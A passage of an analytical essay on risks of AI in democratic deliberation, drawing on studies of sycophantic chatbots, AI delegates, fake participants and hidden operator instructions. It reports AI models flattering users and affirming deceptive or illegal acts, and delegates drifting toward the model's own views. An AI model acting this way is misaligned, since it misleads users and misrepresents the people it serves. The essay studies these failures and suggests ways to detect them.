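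In the imaginary power station example used earlier to explain group polarization, a like-minded group moved each supporter from +2 (three arguments in favor, one against) to +4. An assistant that supplies the three arguments in favor that the supporter hasn't heard, and no objections, moves the supporter to +5. It can say nothing false and still leave the supporter with a more lopsided set of arguments than the group did.

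*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains why a sycophantic model would mislead even a careful reasoner. The model picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis instead of examples that are typical of the world. In the experiment, people tried to discover a rule about numbers, which was that they were even. If someone guesses "multiples of four" and the chatbot offers 8, 12 and 16, the examples fit both the guess and the true rule, so the person becomes more confident but learns nothing. Among participants who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, nearly five times the share among those who used an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot had no instruction to please anyone, yet it performed no differently from one told to confirm people's guesses.

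In other tasks too, a more sycophantic chatbot raised people's certainty by 0.17 to 0.20 standard deviations without making them more accurate (*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026).

An organizer could check for sycophancy by asking the assistant the same question as a supporter and as an opponent, then comparing the facts it gives to each. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) counted sycophantic behaviors in the chatbots' replies as well as asking participants for their impressions, which is sensible because people judge bias badly. The experiment also included a neutral assistant told to present several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, which is a better model for deliberation than an assistant that argues with everybody.

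Getting people to use an AI assistant that challenges them is difficult. Enríquez and his coauthors want assistants to challenge their users sometimes, but they also want using them to be optional. If Rathje and colleagues' participants are typical, the people who most need a challenge will think the assistant is biased and turn it off. A Deliberative Poll has the advantage that participants can't shut out people who disagree with them.

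### Agreement that nobody reached

Before asking AI delegates to divide budgets, Anthis and colleagues had them write policy statements about controlling large groups of AI agents. In all 1,000 of these simulated deliberations, the model drafting the policy ended the discussion at the earliest possible round because the delegates already agreed. The simulated people the delegates represented were easily satisfied with the text.

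The researchers didn't treat this as a success. When they switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another, disagreement appeared. A statement such as "AI agents should have appropriate human oversight" lets each person interpret "appropriate" differently. An organizer could find out whether an agreed text conceals a dispute by asking people to divide 100 points among competing options, or to choose between two costly measures.

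Delegates can also understate users' disagreements before any discussion starts. On Habermolt, opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than opinions written after an interview on the topic. Low and colleagues tested two possible remedies. Agents that users ran outside the platform, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions that were about as similar (0.747, against 0.745 for the platform's own agents). Opinions written for users with longer notes weren't more distinctive either. Both results suggest that the models' shared tendencies outweigh the information in the notes, though people with longer notes could also be more alike to begin with.

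Debate may make this worse. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted toward the model's own leanings as they argued. A party gap measured between delegates could therefore close without any human changing their mind.

An organizer could catch this by surveying people privately and comparing their answers with their delegates'. If the standard deviation is 3 points among the people and 2 among the delegates, a third of the spread has disappeared. A separate interview on every topic would recover some of it, but would use up the time that delegates were meant to save.

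Getting rid of vague statements also involves a trade-off. Low and his coauthors compared ten ways of producing a joint statement from the same opinions, and none was best both at representing the participants and at giving a policymaker something to act on.

### Coaching a delegate

People who use delegates may also try to gain an advantage by instructing them well. In the main simulation by Anthis and colleagues, with 5,947 deliberations, delegates for invented people divided a budget among four priorities. The researchers measured each person's influence by how close the result came to what that person wanted:

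similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets

Suppose someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

Each delegate received randomly assigned instructions. People got more of what they wanted when their delegate was told to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state its preferences in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers also helped, but less than stating them honestly. Whether the delegate was told to use logical arguments or personal stories made no detectable difference.

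Some differences in influence had nothing to do with the delegates' instructions. Delegates that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 had more influence, while those that ran on Mistral Large had less. The differences between models were smaller when all the delegates ran on Gemini models. If participants bring their own delegates, those who can pay for a better model might have more influence.

The simulation used invented people, so it shows that these instructions work, not that real participants would discover them. An organized group could discover them quickly, though, by running its own simulations. The organizer of a deliberation could check whether message length correlates with similarity, and could remove several of the advantages by capping messages, randomizing the speaking order and using one model for everybody. But using one model brings back the shared slant.

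Participants could still mislead their own delegate during the interview. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models this as a game in which people choose strategically what to reveal about their preferences. Rules about the delegate's messages can't prevent this, because participants would mislead the delegate before it writes anything.

Without a coached AI delegate, some people may not be represented at all. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a theoretical study of public budgeting in which AI delegates voted for people who were absent. The results matched those under full turnout. Delegates that only vote have less room for tactics than delegates that argue, so they may be the safer choice when the purpose is to count opinions.

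### Fake participants

Software can pose as people in an online consultation that anyone can join. Suppose 1,000 real people take part and 40% support a proposal. Adding 250 fake supporters would raise measured support to 52% (650 ÷ 1,250), a majority.

Looking for statements with support on every side is a partial defense, since fake supporters on one side can't raise agreement on the other. But fake participants can also pose as members of the opposing side to block a compromise. If 70 of the 100 people on one side accept a statement, 50 fake members of that side who reject it would reduce agreement there to 47% (70 ÷ 150). The bridging score depends on the least favorable group, so infiltrating one group would be enough to block the statement.

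Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, imagines a European country in 2029 where AI personas posing as mothers, soldiers and factory workers argue for a referendum proposal in thousands of online forums, creating an illusion of popular consensus. The scenario is not evidence that this has happened in a deliberation, but Altman reports that persona bots appeared on an unprecedented scale in India's 2024 election.

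Bursts of new accounts and unusually similar comments are possible warning signs, but neither is conclusive. Opinions that AI writes for real people can also look alike, as Low and colleagues' results show. Altman recommends watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-generated text, but they help only if the people behind the fakes use a model that adds them.

Enríquez and his coauthors point to platforms such as Polis and deliberation.io, which verify identities, let people use pseudonyms and limit how much each person can contribute. Selection by lot protects a mini-public even better, because the organizer invites people individually and knows who should be there. Neither measure shows who wrote a contribution, so a verified participant can still paste in a chatbot's opinion, and platforms with delegates are designed for this.

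### Whoever writes the instructions

Rathje and colleagues' first experiment is also evidence of an operator's power. GPT-4o made people more or less extreme depending on a short instruction they never saw. Walter's instruction to move people toward the midpoint was also an operator's choice. A government that runs its own consultation could tell the mediator to favor feasible proposals. That would let officials decide what counts as feasible, even though the instruction sounds harmless.

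Human moderators can refuse a dishonest instruction or tell a journalist about it. An organizer who wanted to corrupt 100 moderators would have to trust all of them to keep quiet, but one person may be enough to change a model's instructions.

An organizer can counter this suspicion by publishing the instructions in advance and having opponents approve them, as they approve the briefing in a Deliberative Poll. Enríquez and his coauthors recommend open-source platforms, which outsiders can inspect. This works well for Polis, since anybody with the votes and the code can recalculate the opinion groups, but less well for a language model, because the operator may not have used the published instructions and the company behind the model may update it at any time.

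If the platform stores every input and output, independent auditors can rerun the instructions and check whether they get similar statements. But auditors would then have access to participants' political opinions, which may discourage the candor that private mediation is supposed to encourage. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the Habermas Machine's predictions of their preferences and letting them correct them. This would catch errors about individuals, but not a slant in the statements they choose from.

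### How the failures recreate group polarization

Sunstein's two mechanisms, a lopsided argument pool and social comparison, both return in a new form.

| Failure | Lopsided argument pool | Social pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted briefing or moderation | Yes, every room hears more from one side | Little, unless the moderator signals approval |
| Minority views missing from summaries | Yes, the missing arguments reach nobody | Yes, dissenters may think they are alone |
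| Sycophantic assistant | Yes, through one-sided facts | Some, since agreement can raise confidence |
| False consensus | Yes, if disagreement never reaches the text | Yes, people see a position that "everyone" accepts |
| Coached delegates | Some, because long messages crowd out others | Some, if delegates give way to stubborn ones |
| Fake participants | Yes, they repeat one side's case | Yes, they invent a majority |
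| Operator control | Depends on the instructions | Depends on the instructions |

For most of these failures, the limited range of arguments people heard is a clearer problem than social pressure. The Deliberative Poll's main defense against social pressure is a private questionnaire, which can't prevent failures where people never heard the other side, as in Colorado's like-minded groups.

Slanted moderation and false consensus can narrow the party gap and make groups more alike on the usual measures, as successful deliberation does. Researchers who look only for signs of polarization would miss these failures.

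### Human moderators make mistakes too

Defenders of AI mediation can fairly ask whether people would do better, given how much the leaders mattered at the public meetings in São Tomé and Príncipe. Anthis and colleagues cite research showing that people of different status and gender often get very unequal speaking time in human groups. Their system removes part of that problem by giving each delegate one message per round and hiding names.

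There are few direct comparisons of AI and humans, and the clearest one favors humans. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. At that rate, if humans affirmed 40 out of 100 actions, the models would affirm about 60. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model also made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. These were personal disputes, so the size of the difference may not carry over to politics.

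The Habermas Machine did better, since participants found its statements less biased than those of untrained humans. But Rathje and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on perceived bias. Trained facilitators, such as those in Tanzania whose own opinions had almost no measurable influence, are a higher standard than untrained humans.

Human and machine translation may have similar weaknesses. Cunningham and his coauthors compared summaries based on the European Parliament's official English translations with ones that models made directly from the original languages. Speakers of less common languages were at a disadvantage either way. The researchers suspect that the official translators, who often worked through a third language, had already lost some of the meaning. However, the study's similarity measure is less reliable for those languages.

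Neither they nor Zhu, Yang and colleagues gave the same summarizing task to trained humans. It would be fairly cheap to have a few experienced rapporteurs summarize the same 300 opinions and ask the people who wrote those opinions to rate both versions without knowing which was which. If minorities felt equally overlooked in both, the problem would lie in the act of summarizing, and replacing the model with a person wouldn't solve it.
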